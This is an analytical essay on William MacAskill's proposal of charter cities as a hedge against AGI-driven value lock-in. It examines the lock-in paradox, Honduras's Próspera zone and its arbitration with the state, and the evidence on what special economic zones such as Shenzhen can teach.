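# Charter cities and the "morally exploratory world" as a hedge against AI lock-in

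## What did MacAskill propose, and why?

A charter city is a new city with laws and administration different from those of the country around it. Most promoters of the idea have wanted economic growth in poor countries. In 2009 the economist Paul Romer proposed building such a city on a host country's land under the jurisdiction of an outside guarantor nation, as Coburn recounts in *Charter Citizen* (2014). William MacAskill is an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to direct money and careers to where they help most. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he suggests charter cities for a different reason, as one way to stop humanity from settling too early on a single set of values.

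In the book, MacAskill argues for longtermism, the view that improving the prospects of people in the distant future is a key moral priority. He suggests charter cities because he fears what he calls value lock-in, an event after which one value system, or one set of them, persists for an extremely long time. The event that worries him most is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Later work, such as Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, also applies "lock-in" to distributions of power and institutional arrangements.

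### The argument from value lock-in

MacAskill builds the argument over two chapters, one on moral change and one on lock-in. Reduced to premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. The values a society ends up with are contingent. They depend on particular people and events, and could have come out otherwise.
2. Present values are probably wrong in part.
3. AGI could make a ruling ideology permanent, whatever that ideology happens to be when AGI arrives.
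4. So people alive now should keep humanity's options open, and put off any irreversible choice of values until there has been far more moral progress.

His main evidence for the first premise is the abolition of slavery. He follows the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who calls the British antislavery movement "a historical accident" that might never have happened, and gives much of the credit to a small group of Quakers. *What We Owe the Future* also presents the historian David Eltis's rival view that the spread of liberal and free-market thought made abolition very likely, because people who believed in equal rights had to oppose slavery to be consistent. MacAskill replies that societies live with moral inconsistency for a very long time. Most countries accept alcohol and tobacco while they ban other drugs, and people who are outraged by the abuse of a dog tolerate factory farming.

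The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that this history is one-sided because it treats moral persuasion as the cause and omits revolution, war and the buying off of slaveowners. His complaint seems fair about how moral change happens, but it weakens the premise less, since an outcome that depended on who won a war is also contingent.

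The second premise follows fairly naturally from the first, because if luck played a large part in which values won, there is little reason to think those values are correct. In *Will MacAskill*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, MacAskill observed that had the Nazis won the war, people today would be congratulating themselves on the moral progress that followed. Patel objected that if present values are a lucky draw, better than average, a long period of further change might make them worse. MacAskill answered that moral change isn't a random walk, because good arguments have some influence on what people believe, but added, "I think it's a weak force, unfortunately." This matters because keeping options open is worthwhile only if better views tend to gain ground over time, and a weak tendency needs protecting.

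### How AGI could make values permanent

Past ruling ideologies lost power when rulers died, their successors had other ideas, or neighbours invaded. MacAskill claims that AGI could remove all of these sources of change. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the key passages at length in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*.

AGI is software, so it can make any number of exact copies of itself, keep backups, and move to new machines when the old ones wear out. An AGI could therefore keep the same goal indefinitely. People could give such a system their own values by building agents whose goals closely match theirs, writing a fixed picture of the future into the system's code, or "uploading", which means running a copy of a human mind on a computer.

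Durable values become locked in only if whoever holds them also dominates. MacAskill argues partly from economics that this could happen. A country with AGI could expand its economy simply by making more AI workers, and if those workers also kept improving, growth would accelerate until it reached physical limits. A state or company with that lead might gain power that he compares in scale to the East India Company's in India. He thinks conquest may well be the most likely route to a single dominant value system, which would then have no competitors left to displace it. He described the end state to Patel as "immortal leaders and no competition", and put the chance of such control arriving this century at something like 10%.

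*AGI and Lock-In*, a more technical treatment, reaches a similar conclusion about feasibility: AGI would allow people to preserve detailed specifications of values, and to build institutions that competently pursue them for at least millions of years. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, notices a condition in the technical argument MacAskill cites. It supposes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself, which Schliesser regards as a utopian hope of world peace. The objection works against lock-in by agreement. It leaves lock-in by conquest standing, and that is the version MacAskill worries about more. (Hanson has a separate doubt, that immortality gives neither stable values nor world domination.)

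MacAskill thinks events other than AGI could also cause lock-in. A world government could, especially one that preferred ideological conformity, because it too would end competition between states. Early space settlement could as well, since the first settlers could fix the norms, laws and distribution of power that determine who gets access to everything beyond Earth. But MacAskill also told Patel that if many groups with different visions of the good settled different solar systems, diversity would last a very long time, because a settled system is hard to conquer. He fears control established before the settlers leave.

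### The morally exploratory world

MacAskill's alternative is a "morally exploratory world", arranged so that moral views improve over time and better ones tend to win. Going by Schliesser's page references, he discusses it on about pages 96 to 102 of the book. He begins by complaining that the world's societies are becoming more alike. His most striking example, on page 97, is that uniformity in the global response to Covid-19 caused millions of deaths. Schliesser could find no support for that figure in the book's notes.

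The first component is delay. MacAskill argues that humanity should keep its options open as far as it can, which includes avoiding smaller lock-ins along the way. The ideal version is the "long reflection", a stable period, safe from catastrophe, in which people debate what a good life is before doing anything irreversible. He thinks it could be worth spending many centuries on this. In a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (Schliesser 2023), he also gives a strategic reason for delay: visibly ruling out lock-in would remove the pressure to get there first, and so prevent a race in which the contestants skimp on precautions against an AGI takeover or resort to force.

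MacAskill next turns to political experimentalism (p. 99), by which he means deliberately increasing cultural and intellectual diversity. Charter cities belong under this heading.

Free speech follows because experiments and arguments are useless if nobody can report them. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* quotes MacAskill calling it "crucial to enable better ideas to spread". The review also highlights his support for "fairly free migration", which lets people "vote with their feet" by leaving bad societies for better ones. Migration protects people from being stuck in a failed experiment, and where they move is some evidence of which societies are worth living in.

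The last component is a set of rules under which moral views spread by persuasion. MacAskill names reason, reflection and empathy as the right mechanisms. Higher fertility, faster growth and conquest all help a society's values crowd out others, but they don't make that society morally better. He suggests international norms or laws to stop any single country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. He also lists immigration among the ways a culture gains power, so this component conflicts a little with free movement. People may flock to a city because it is rich, and its values would then spread for a reason unrelated to their merit.

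### The charter-city passage

The core of MacAskill's suggestion, as Quillette's *The Problems with Longtermism* (2022) reproduces it, takes up five sentences, or about ninety words, of a 352-page book. He says charter cities tend to attract people who want freer markets, but "there is no necessary connection between these two ideas." A founder could base a city on almost any social structure, and MacAskill imagines Marxist, environmentalist and "anarchist communitarian" cities. He writes that "we could find out, empirically, which of these brings about the best society." He adds that people could try to cultivate diverse cultures as well as diverse formal institutions.

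MacAskill's real-world example, on page 100, is Shenzhen, the Chinese special economic zone of 1979. Incomes there rose enormously, and its reforms then spread to the rest of the country. Shenzhen experimented with economic liberalisation, so it illustrates the kind of charter city that he had just said was only one among many.

Charter cities are one way to pursue one part of what MacAskill proposes, not a worked-out programme. In *The Weight of Forever*, a long review that reconstructs the book's whole argument, Wolfendale mentions them only once, in a parenthesis, as an example of political experimentation. Someone could accept the rest of MacAskill's argument and still think charter cities a poor way to act on it.

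Matt Johnson, the reviewer in Quillette, rejects the charter cities and has doubts about the larger project. He finds the call for a plurality of values reasonable in theory but can't see how preventing lock-in would work in practice, and he thinks widening disagreement over fundamental values, including democracy, is a more pressing threat. He asks whether anyone would vote to become a subject of the anarchist communitarian experiment, and doubts that cities would adopt a wide range of ideologies unless someone imposed it. He also argues that culture grows from the bottom up, so nobody can design a range of cultures. MacAskill's proposal of free migration partly answers these objections, since people would choose to live in the cities. But it leaves open who would found the unpopular ones and what would happen to people already living on the site.

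The idea goes back to John Stuart Mill, whom MacAskill cites with approval on page 99. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that because people are fallible, it is useful to have different ways of living, just as it is useful to have different opinions. He called these "experiments of living" and thought that practice would show their worth. MacAskill applies the idea to whole cities. Mill was mainly defending individuals who choose an unusual life and bear most of the consequences themselves, whereas a city can use courts and police to enforce its way of life on residents who were outvoted and children who never chose to live there.

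MacAskill also attributes to Mill the idea of a marketplace in which the best ideas win, which Schliesser says is a misreading. Mill wrote in the same book that persecution can suppress a truth for centuries. On that view, variety needs active protection. This suits MacAskill's argument better than the marketplace does, because he worries that the wrong ideas might win and then stay dominant.

### The lock-in paradox

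MacAskill accepts that a morally exploratory world would not maintain itself. Under complete laissez-faire, he argues, ideologies whose followers build the most military power and try to eliminate their competitors would suppress the rest. Some institutions and ideas therefore have to be locked in to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. Wolfendale treats it as a variant of the paradox of tolerance, the puzzle of whether a tolerant society must refuse to tolerate those who would destroy it.

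A Happier World, a sympathetic video series based on the book, calls this "a paradox we're happy to live with". In a fuller answer, MacAskill told Patel that a liberal constitution binds a country in certain ways but still leaves room for many moral outlooks and ways of life. He said the world could do the same, with strong treaties on a few matters such as climate change and weapons of mass destruction, but no government imposing a vision of the good.

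This makes the problem smaller, since a few rules about how people may compete for influence are far less than a complete morality. But the rules are not neutral. Schliesser points out that preserving a plurality of values is different from accepting deep moral disagreement, which would also mean tolerating closed-minded and morally cautious views. MacAskill's world has room for a Marxist city, as long as the city lets people leave and critics speak. A community that thinks its survival depends on keeping rival ideas out would have to change or break the rules. *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a mostly sympathetic review, acknowledges that openness is itself a controversial value that later generations may regret, but still defends it as the most prudent way to respect their autonomy.

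Enforcement is harder, because a cap on the size or dominance of countries requires something strong enough to restrain the largest of them. Patel suggested to MacAskill that central powers in federations, such as the United States and the European Union, tend to grow whatever their constitutions say. MacAskill replied that this might not be a worry if the culture at the centre is liberal and favours moral diversity. That reply is close to circular, because the fixed rules were supposed to protect diversity in case the culture stopped favouring it. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) makes a related criticism of the long reflection and of "viatopia", MacAskill's more recent idea of a waystation from which humanity could steer towards a very good future. It argues that both "sound liberal in the abstract but risk illiberalism when implemented."

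The constitutional model also doesn't settle how firmly to fix the rules. MacAskill admires the durability of the US Constitution, but notes that a proposed amendment would have protected slavery, and that locking it in would have been horrible. If later generations can amend the rules that protect openness, a determined faction can remove them. If they can't, then people who admit that their values are probably partly wrong have bound everyone after them to some of those values. MacAskill's answer reduces how much has to be locked in, but the paradox still applies to the rules that do.

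### Three jobs for a charter city

In the passage on charter cities, MacAskill doesn't say exactly how a city would help against lock-in. It might help in at least three ways, which have different requirements.

A charter city might produce knowledge, which is what MacAskill has in mind when he writes "empirically". To do this, outsiders have to be able to see how the city did, work out why, and learn something they couldn't have learned from existing societies. The city doesn't need to last after they have learned it.

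A charter city might also keep rival values alive, which is closer to the remark about a diversity of cultures. For this purpose, a city that nobody wants to copy matters as much as a popular one, and it has to survive and pass on its outlook for as long as the danger of lock-in lasts. This purpose can conflict with the first, because other places tend to copy a successful experiment and so become more alike, as happened when the rest of China took up Shenzhen's reforms.

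Charter cities might also spread power, so that no one government or company could impose its values on everybody else. MacAskill doesn't claim this for them, but his account of AGI suggests that it matters a great deal, because permanence depends on the absence of competitors. His example of an open age also suggests this. He compares the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, when Confucians, Legalists, Mohists and others competed for influence. Schliesser notes that historians also call that era the Warring States period, and there was no empire to enforce one doctrine. The competition ended in 221 BC, when the state of Qin conquered the others and moved against the rival schools. A charter city exists by permission of its host state, so the Marxist and anarchist cities MacAskill describes would need their own revenue and some protection from the government that licensed them before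 they could be competitors in this sense.

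## What happened when Honduras tried to create charter cities?

Under Romer's plan, the host country would set aside empty land and publish a charter of rules for it. People would move there only if the rules suited them, and could leave whenever they liked. A country with trusted institutions, such as Canada, would act as guarantor and enforce the charter, to reassure people who didn't trust the host's courts or who feared that a later government would change its mind. Much of the moral case rested on the empty land and voluntary entry, since a city without earlier inhabitants governs only people who chose to live there.

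Romer first tried Madagascar, where President Marc Ravalomanana was interested. Ravalomanana lost power in March 2009 after protests driven partly by a separate plan to lease a vast area of farmland to the South Korean company Daewoo. The protests might have served as a warning about how people react when a government hands land to foreigners.

The Honduran Congress passed a law for special development regions in 2011, and Romer expected to chair a commission of outsiders that would oversee them. He left in September 2012, after a government agency signed an agreement with a private developer without showing it to the commission. Officials had then told him that the commission had no legal standing because the government had never published the decree appointing its members.

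The zones Honduras eventually created had a written charter, but no foreign state guaranteed it. A company took over much of the founding role, on land beside an existing village. The nearest thing to a guarantor was a trade treaty that let US investors sue Honduras before international arbitrators, who can award money but can't run a city's courts or police.

### The legal history, 2011 to 2024

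ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) contains most of the legal history. ICSID is the World Bank's centre for disputes between foreign investors and states, and the decision comes from the case Próspera's owners brought against Honduras.

The 2011 law lasted about a year. In October 2012 the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional by four votes to one. In December Congress dismissed the four judges in the majority. Congress said this was because they had ruled against a law for purging the police, but it kept the only judge who had backed the regions.

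Congress then amended the constitution. Amendments need a second vote in the following legislative session, but Congress held both votes within a week because a new session had opened in between. The preamble to Congreso Nacional de Honduras' *Decreto No. 120-2013* (2013) gives the dates of the two decrees as 23 and 30 January 2013. This law, published that September, created the Zones for Employment and Economic Development, or ZEDEs. A lawyer challenged it in January 2014, and the reconstituted court upheld it in May.

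Xiomara Castro, a left-wing opponent of the zones, won the presidency in November 2021. In April 2022 Congress passed one decree repealing the ZEDE law and another removing the zones from the constitution. The repeal took effect at once, but the constitutional amendment needed ratification in the next session and never got it. For more than two years, the constitution therefore allowed zones that no statute governed. Próspera welcomed the failure to ratify as a "window of opportunity" for a settlement, according to Radio América. By the time MacAskill's book came out in August 2022, Congress had already repealed the law that created the best-known attempt at a charter city.

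The rector of the national university challenged the zones' legal framework in court in July 2021, before the election. Congress had not finished abolishing the framework when, on 20 September 2024, the full Supreme Court declared all of it unconstitutional from the beginning. Reuters' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* reported that the majority found that the framework breached constitutional articles "written in stone", which no Congress may amend. The ruling barred new zones. A court spokesman said it also implied that the existing ones were illegal, but that the court would have to explain separately what should happen to those.

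Astral Codex Ten's *Model City Monday 2/3/25* (2025) presents the rulings roughly as each party getting the answer it wanted from its own judges, though it says the conservatives had packed the court while Castro's side filled the seats in the routine way. The investors reject that distinction and call the 2024 court "stacked". Of the three main rulings, only the one in 2012 went against the government of the day, and four of the judges responsible soon lost their jobs. An investor in 2014 therefore had reason to doubt that a favourable judgment from their replacements would last.

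### How Próspera works

Erick Brimen, a US national, and his partners set up the company Honduras Próspera in Delaware in 2017. On 29 December that year it formally applied to found a zone on the island of Roatán. The Committee for the Adoption of Best Practices, the national body that oversaw the ZEDEs, certified the zone the same day. (The company had been working on the plan with Honduran officials for some time.)

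Próspera describes the zone as a local government similar to a municipality and denies that it is a private, for-profit city. That was formally correct under the ZEDE law. A technical secretary heads the zone and issues its rules, and the national committee approved the charter. But Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the investors' account of the case, lists developing and refining the zone's regulatory framework among the company's activities.

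The charter sets up a nine-member council, with five members elected and four appointed by the company. Decisions need a two-thirds majority, or six votes, so the company's appointees can block any decision if they vote together, but they can't pass one alone.

Taxes are low, at roughly 5% of personal income and 1% of a business's gross revenue. More unusually, a firm in a regulated industry can choose its regulation. It can adopt the rules of a country on an approved list, propose its own rules for approval, or work under common law and carry insurance against the harm it might do. This has attracted biotechnology companies and medical tourism. The zone's most famous clinic, Minicircle, "is either confused or fraudulent", according to Astral Codex Ten, which is broadly friendly to the project.

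Disputes go by default to the Próspera Arbitration Center, a Texas company that Honduras Próspera founded with several US judges and legal scholars. The charter also provides for the zone's own police, criminal investigators, prosecutors and prisons. This was delicate from the start, because the constitutional articles that permitted the zones kept them under national law in matters of justice administration, defence, foreign relations and elections.

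Próspera's backers include Pronomos Capital, a fund for new cities with money from the investor Peter Thiel. In January 2025, four months after the court's ruling, a funding round led by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase raised another $30 million. Population figures are a poor guide to the zone's size because they can include "e-residents", who register online and live elsewhere. Impunity Observer, which campaigns for the zones, cites a Próspera co-founder's estimate of 1,400 jobs there and about 1,600 more in two other zones, Morazán and Orquídea. Criterio.hn's *ZEDE Próspera*, a hostile investigation, reports that more than four million square metres of land, or about 1,000 acres, was brought into the zone through several companies.

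### The dispute with Crawfish Rock

Próspera's first site lay between the Pristine Bay resort area and Crawfish Rock, a small village of mostly Black, English-speaking islanders. According to the 2017 application, the company had secured rights to buy 188 acres, with about a kilometre of beach, and was in early talks over another 350 acres immediately around them.

Villagers who oppose the zone say the developers first presented it as an ordinary tourism and property project, and that they learned only later it would have its own government. They say nobody properly consulted them, which they regard as a breach of their rights as an Afro-Honduran community. The constitution required a referendum before a zone could take in a populated area, but made an exception for thinly populated land, so there was no vote. The villagers' greatest fear is losing their homes, because the 2013 law let the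 state expropriate land for the zones and a neighboring developer wanted to expand. A quarrel over the village's water supply made relations worse.

The company, by contrast, says it buys land only from willing sellers and would not accept expropriated land. Próspera ZEDE has published separate statements on expropriation, prior consent and the effects on Afro-Honduran communities. In the arbitration, the investors say they had support from neighbouring communities in 2018 and 2019 and spent money developing them.

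Both accounts could be partly true. Some neighbours may have welcomed jobs and investment in 2018 without understanding that they came with a new jurisdiction. The company may be sincere about expropriation, but its promise doesn't fully answer the villagers' objection, because the power to expropriate belonged to the state and a later owner of the company could take a different view. The people of Crawfish Rock also lived outside the zone, so they had no say over its council. Romer had wanted empty land partly to avoid this kind of dispute.

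### The arbitration

Honduras Próspera and two affiliated companies filed their claim at ICSID in December 2022 under CAFTA-DR, the free-trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. They had first sent Honduras two formal letters, which appear to have gone unanswered. But Radio América reported that Pedro Barquero, a minister in Castro's government, agreed to talks to head off the claim and said he was ready to meet without conditions. The talks didn't prevent the companies from filing.

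The investors put their loss at about $10.7 billion. A $10 billion claim would equal two thirds of Honduras's annual budget, according to Astral Codex Ten. One news report in April 2026 put the figure at $1.6 billion, so the amount now at stake is unclear. In their October 2025 memorial, the investors ask the tribunal to restore what they had, or failing that, to award them money based on what the zone would have earned had Honduras left it alone. That is how the claim can be so much larger than the investment, which Jorge Colindres, the technical secretary, has put at a little over $100 million.

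Under the ZEDE law, investors could sign legal stability agreements with a term of at least ten years. If Congress repealed the law, it would stay in force for those investors for the agreed period. Honduras Próspera signed such an agreement in March 2021 and amended it that November, ten days before the election that Castro won. According to ICSID's summary of the text, the protection ran until January 2064 or until ten years after a repeal, whichever came first. On that wording, it would end in April 2032.

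The investors still claim 50 years. One of their arguments relies on the most-favoured-nation clause in CAFTA-DR, a promise to treat US investors no worse than those of any other country. They say Honduras's treaty with Kuwait gives Kuwaiti investors 50 years of stability, so US investors are entitled to the same. Honduras answers that the stability agreement doesn't bind the republic. The official who signed it for the state was the technical secretary of Próspera, the zone it protected.

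Honduras first argued that the investors should have gone through the Honduran courts before turning to ICSID, which they admitted they hadn't done. It relied on a sentence in its 1988 decree approving the ICSID convention, placed between the last article and the list of signatories. The tribunal described the sentence as "buried" and noted that Honduras seems never to have invoked it at ICSID before May 2023, despite four earlier cases there. The tribunal rejected the objection in February 2025. In March 2026 it also refused to hear Honduras's remaining objections in a separate stage before the merits.

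Meanwhile, Honduras gave notice in February 2024 that it would leave the ICSID convention. It was out by the end of August, but its withdrawal did not stop a case registered in 2023.

### Próspera under a friendlier government

According to Astral Codex Ten, Próspera was partly waiting in early 2025 for the conservatives to return, take back the Supreme Court and have the zones declared constitutional again. The conservatives did return to power when Nasry Asfura won the November 2025 election and took office in January 2026. ICSID (2026) announced that Honduras had ratified the convention again on 17 July, and membership took effect on 16 August.

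But the zones did not regain their legal status. The 2024 ruling stands, and Próspera has kept operating despite it. La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026) reported a biotechnology deal between Próspera and a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA in July.

Then on 15 September the zone appointed a "civil prosecutor". The attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, had been considering talks with Próspera, but said that recent events had led the state to look at other legal routes (Lopez, 2026, *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*). His office filed a criminal complaint against Colindres and the new appointee, Alberto Hernández Franks, alleging treason and usurpation of public functions. Aspra argued that no appointment made under the framework could be valid, since the court had struck it down from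 its origin (Quintero, 2026, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*). The public prosecutors will decide whether to bring charges.

Próspera replied on 22 September by proposing a round table with the attorney general's office and other Honduran institutions (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026). A few days earlier, the head of the National Anti-Corruption Council had also called for talks based on the court's ruling, which she thought left matters unresolved (Ortega, *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para resolver situación de las Zede*, 2026). The arbitrators planned to visit Roatán and the mainland city of La Ceiba in October to inspect the investments. As of early December 2026, they have not yet issued their award.

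Próspera's investors say that Honduras has harassed them but "stops short" of making them close. One plausible reason is the arbitration, since shutting the zone by force would help the investors argue that Honduras had expropriated them. If so, the treaty has to some extent protected the zone's existence, but not its legal autonomy. Próspera warns that legal instability, violence and expropriation are risks to homes, businesses and contracts in the zone.

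### Can a host state bind its successors?

The investors have a serious argument for legal stability. A new city takes decades to pay for itself, and nobody will build roads and a port if the next government can cancel the rules. Countries with a history of instability have the most trouble attracting long-term money because investors don't believe their promises. They can attract it only if they find a way to bind themselves. Honduras did this in its constitution, a statute and a contract, and it marketed the result abroad. The investors complain of a view of sovereignty on which a state "cannot be bound at all, even by its own commitments". They could fairly add that, on that view, Honduras couldn't borrow money or sign a treaty either. People who took jobs or bought homes in the zone also relied on Honduras's promises.

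Opponents can accept that states may bind themselves and still deny that this promise was valid. The Congress that made it had just removed the judges who stood in the way. Juan Orlando Hernández, then president of Congress, went on to promote the zones as president of Honduras. A US court later convicted him of drug trafficking, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025. People living near the zones never voted on them. Another objection would apply even if everyone involved had behaved impeccably. A ZEDE hands over courts, policing and lawmaking on part of the national territory, whereas a government bond commits later taxpayers to a payment. Castro called this "privatizing our sovereignty", and the Honduran Supreme Court held that no Congress had the power to do it.

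Many opponents also object that some parties now get to ignore the law. In *Próspera*, an editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, Flores (2026) complains that a foreign company keeps operating in defiance of the Supreme Court while the authorities evict a protest camp of the Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people. The protesters were asking Honduras to obey four Inter-American Court of Human Rights judgments in their favour.

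The investors seem to have a stronger claim to compensation than to continued governing power. Honduras could repay what they spent in reliance on its promises and still take back its jurisdiction. But if compensation covers decades of expected income, voters may be unable to afford to use their right to end the zone. The ten-year period in the ZEDE law looks like a reasonable compromise, since it gives residents and businesses time to adjust and leaves the final decision with the electorate. Neither side is defending it now. The investors want 50 years, and under the court's reasoning the promise was void from the start.

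This is a small version of MacAskill's lock-in paradox. An unusual way of life is insecure in a city whose autonomy the host country can revoke after any election, but making that autonomy irrevocable takes a choice away from later voters. Romer's guarantor wouldn't have avoided this dilemma, because a foreign state strong enough to hold Honduras to the charter would have been overruling Honduran voters by more than financial means, just as the arbitrators may overrule them with money.

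Other experiments would also find it hard to get the kind of protection Próspera has. CAFTA-DR covers foreign investors, and the size of a claim depends on what the investment was worth. An anarchist commune or Marxist city like those MacAskill imagines, with local members and little capital, would have almost nothing to threaten its host country with.

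## Do experimental cities teach the world anything about how to live?

Shenzhen is MacAskill's only real example of what outsiders might learn if a host state left a charter city alone for thirty years. It probably taught China something about economic policy, but that is a much narrower subject than how to live.

### Shenzhen

In 1980 the Chinese government turned about 300 square kilometres around a town of 30,000 people near Hong Kong into a special economic zone. The historian Quinn Slobodian says in the University of Oxford's *A conversation with Quinn Slobodian* that people in the zone, unlike those in the rest of China, could treat land as a commodity, hire and fire workers, set up foreign-owned firms and take money out of the country.

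In a sentence quoted by Quillette, MacAskill writes that average income there grew by a factor of two hundred over forty years, without mentioning inflation. In their 2021 review of the case for charter cities, the researchers Schukraft and Bernard cite World Bank figures of $122 a head in 1980 and $13,196 in 2008, also without mentioning an adjustment. Those figures are probably not adjusted for inflation. If so, US inflation accounts for a factor of about 2.6, and income rose about fortyfold in real terms rather than a hundredfold. If MacAskill's figure is also unadjusted, the real increase was sixty- or seventyfold, because US prices roughly tripled over forty years.

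That is still a very large rise, but the incomes at the start and end belong to mostly different people. The population grew to more than 12 million, so nearly everyone counted at the end had moved in or was the child of someone who had. Part of the gain came from attracting productive people.

Sarah Moser, a geographer at McGill University, gives other reasons for caution in Cato Unbound's *The Future Is Already Here* (2018), where she calls the use of China as a model "cherry picking of the highest order". The Pearl River Delta, where Shenzhen lies, had long been a trading region with ties to emigrants abroad, and foreign companies had waited thirty years to get into the Chinese market.

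China did extend the zone's rules to other places. Mark Lutter, founder of the Charter Cities Institute, a nonprofit that promotes and advises such projects, describes how in Cato Unbound's *Local Governments Are Changing the World*. Within four years the government had chosen 14 coastal cities for similar policies. Three river deltas followed a year later, then the Pudong district of Shanghai in 1990 and the inland provincial capitals in 1992. Schukraft and Bernard are very unsure how much of this to credit to Shenzhen's example and how much to pressure from countries that wanted to trade with China.

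Matt Johnson, the Quillette reviewer, points out that Shenzhen's reforms had already worked in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. On that view, they revealed little that was new, but they may have persuaded Chinese officials who would have ignored a foreign example. This kind of persuasion requires a government willing to learn. Schukraft and Bernard remark that South Korea's success has not convinced North Korea to liberalise.

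Shenzhen tested economic policy while the Communist Party kept its monopoly on power. Nobody there could try out a different political system, so Shenzhen provides very little evidence about whether a city could test one.

### The record of other zones

In their report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, Schukraft and Bernard relied mainly on the World Bank's *Special Economic Zones* (2017) to assess how a typical zone had done. The World Bank's researchers used satellite measurements of light at night to estimate the growth of 346 zones in 22 countries between 2007 and 2012. The median zone's growth ratio relative to its country was 0.95, and only 65 zones outperformed the national average by more than 10%.

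The World Bank team also found that most policy features, including corporate tax breaks and an independent regulator, had little bearing on growth. Costs, industrial history and access to large markets mattered more. Schukraft and Bernard infer that nobody really knows how to design a zone for growth, and that a charter city would be even harder to design because it is more complicated.

They then modelled the return on money spent promoting charter cities. They expected $127 of benefit per dollar over fifty years, against the $1,000 they require of a top cause, with a roughly even chance of a negative return. The model counts only the incomes of a city's residents. It omits the value of what the world might learn from the experiment, which is the figure that matters for MacAskill's purposes and which nobody has estimated. They found no good way to estimate it and no advocate who had made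 a full case for it.

Lutter replied that ordinary zones are the wrong comparison. Most cover less than 1,000 acres, serve a single industry and offer weak reforms under rules set by the central government, whereas a charter city would need tens of thousands of acres and its own legal environment. The World Bank data partly support him, since the sample excluded zones larger than ten square kilometres and the bigger zones within it did better. The sample also excluded zones that never took off, so its average overstates how well zones perform. Bernard answered that large, autonomous zones with many industries would be the ideal comparison, but he and Schukraft had found no study of them, and he thought relying on Shenzhen alone would be worse than using ordinary zones.

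Researchers could settle much of this by comparing the growth of large zones that have real power over their own rules with that of similar sites where a government planned a zone but built it late or never. They would use founding documents to list every such zone above a certain size, so that nobody chose cases by their success. Lutter would be right if the large zones clearly outgrew the comparison sites, but Shenzhen would look like an outlier if they did no better than small zones.

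Newer research hasn't made that comparison:

- Aliu, Mansour and Waerzeggers (2026), in *Special Economic Zones and How to Tax Them*, review the worldwide evidence for the International Monetary Fund. They find mixed results and little extra employment, with the best performance in large, well-governed zones near major markets.
- Limosani, Millemaci and colleagues (2025), in *Do Special Economic Zones Boost Employment?*, combine 851 estimates from 33 studies. After they correct for the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive results, the average effect on employment is close to zero, though developing countries do gain.
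- *Role of Special Economic Zones in Shaping Viet Nam's Local Business Environment* (2026) reports that wider zone coverage raised employment and revenues.
- *Do Special Economic Zones foster economic development?* (2026) uses South African tax records and finds that firms in zones generally underperform other firms.
- Githinji, Hornok and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing the Role of Special Economic Zones in Africa*, conclude that governance structure and the strength of incentives are key to performance.

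The last finding is the most encouraging for charter cities, because it conflicts with the World Bank's result that design hardly matters. But all of this research is about jobs, exports and growth.

### How much could twenty cities show?

Even for growth, researchers would struggle to detect anything but a large difference between systems. Suppose there are ten cities under each of two systems, and growth rates vary between cities under the same system with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, because of location, luck and leadership. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then 2 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.9 points. At the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if it were about 2.8 times the standard error, or 2.5 points a year.

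Few systems differ by that much. In the Charter Cities Institute's own model, a charter city grows 1.5 points faster than its host country in the neutral case and 2.5 points faster in the optimistic one. An experiment with twenty cities would be more likely to miss a 1.5-point difference than to detect it. Detecting a one-point difference reliably would take about 63 cities per system, or 126 in all. Schukraft and Bernard estimate that one city would cost between $500 million and $10 billion, so 126 would cost at least $63 billion. They also expect years of planning, perhaps a decade of building and at least another decade before anyone could judge the results, which is a long wait if AGI is near.

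Self-selection would bias the results however many cities there were. Committed environmentalists would move to the environmentalist city, which might flourish because of their commitment, so its rules could fail badly among people who cared less. Free exit adds to the bias, because unhappy residents leave and the contented ones remain to answer surveys. A city with too many applicants could admit people by lottery, so that researchers could compare winners with losers. The comparison would show what the city did for people who wanted to live there, but not whether everyone else should adopt its rules.

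A harder problem is that moral systems disagree about what counts as success. A Marxist might judge a city by who owns its workplaces. An environmentalist might accept lower growth to do right by other species, and an anarchist might regard a rich city with bosses as a failure. Growth is a convenient measure, but using it to choose between the three would favour whichever view already valued growth most.

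Cities could still test the factual claims that moral views depend on. If anarchists say that neighbours can keep the peace without police, researchers can see whether they do in a city that has none. If critics of markets say that competition makes people lonely, researchers can compare loneliness in cities with more and less of it. Results like these might change many minds, but they would not establish how much wealth a society should give up for equality.

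### What real projects have tried

So far, founders have offered much less variety than MacAskill imagines. Aliu and colleagues estimate that charter cities and urban revitalisation projects together make up about 5% of the world's special zones. The rest exist mostly for trade or industry.

Recent large projects outside Honduras follow the same pattern. Malaysia and Singapore launched a 3,500-square-kilometre zone in Johor in 2025, according to the company Commenda. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is planning a 430-square-kilometre zone outside Kinshasa to capture more value from its cobalt, copper and coltan before export. Both are big enough to interest Lutter, but neither tests a moral view. Craib (2025) notes that El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, has been planning a Bitcoin City on the slopes of a volcano. That project comes a little closer to testing one, since many Bitcoin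 enthusiasts hold strong views about whether states should control money, but it is still mainly an experiment in finance.

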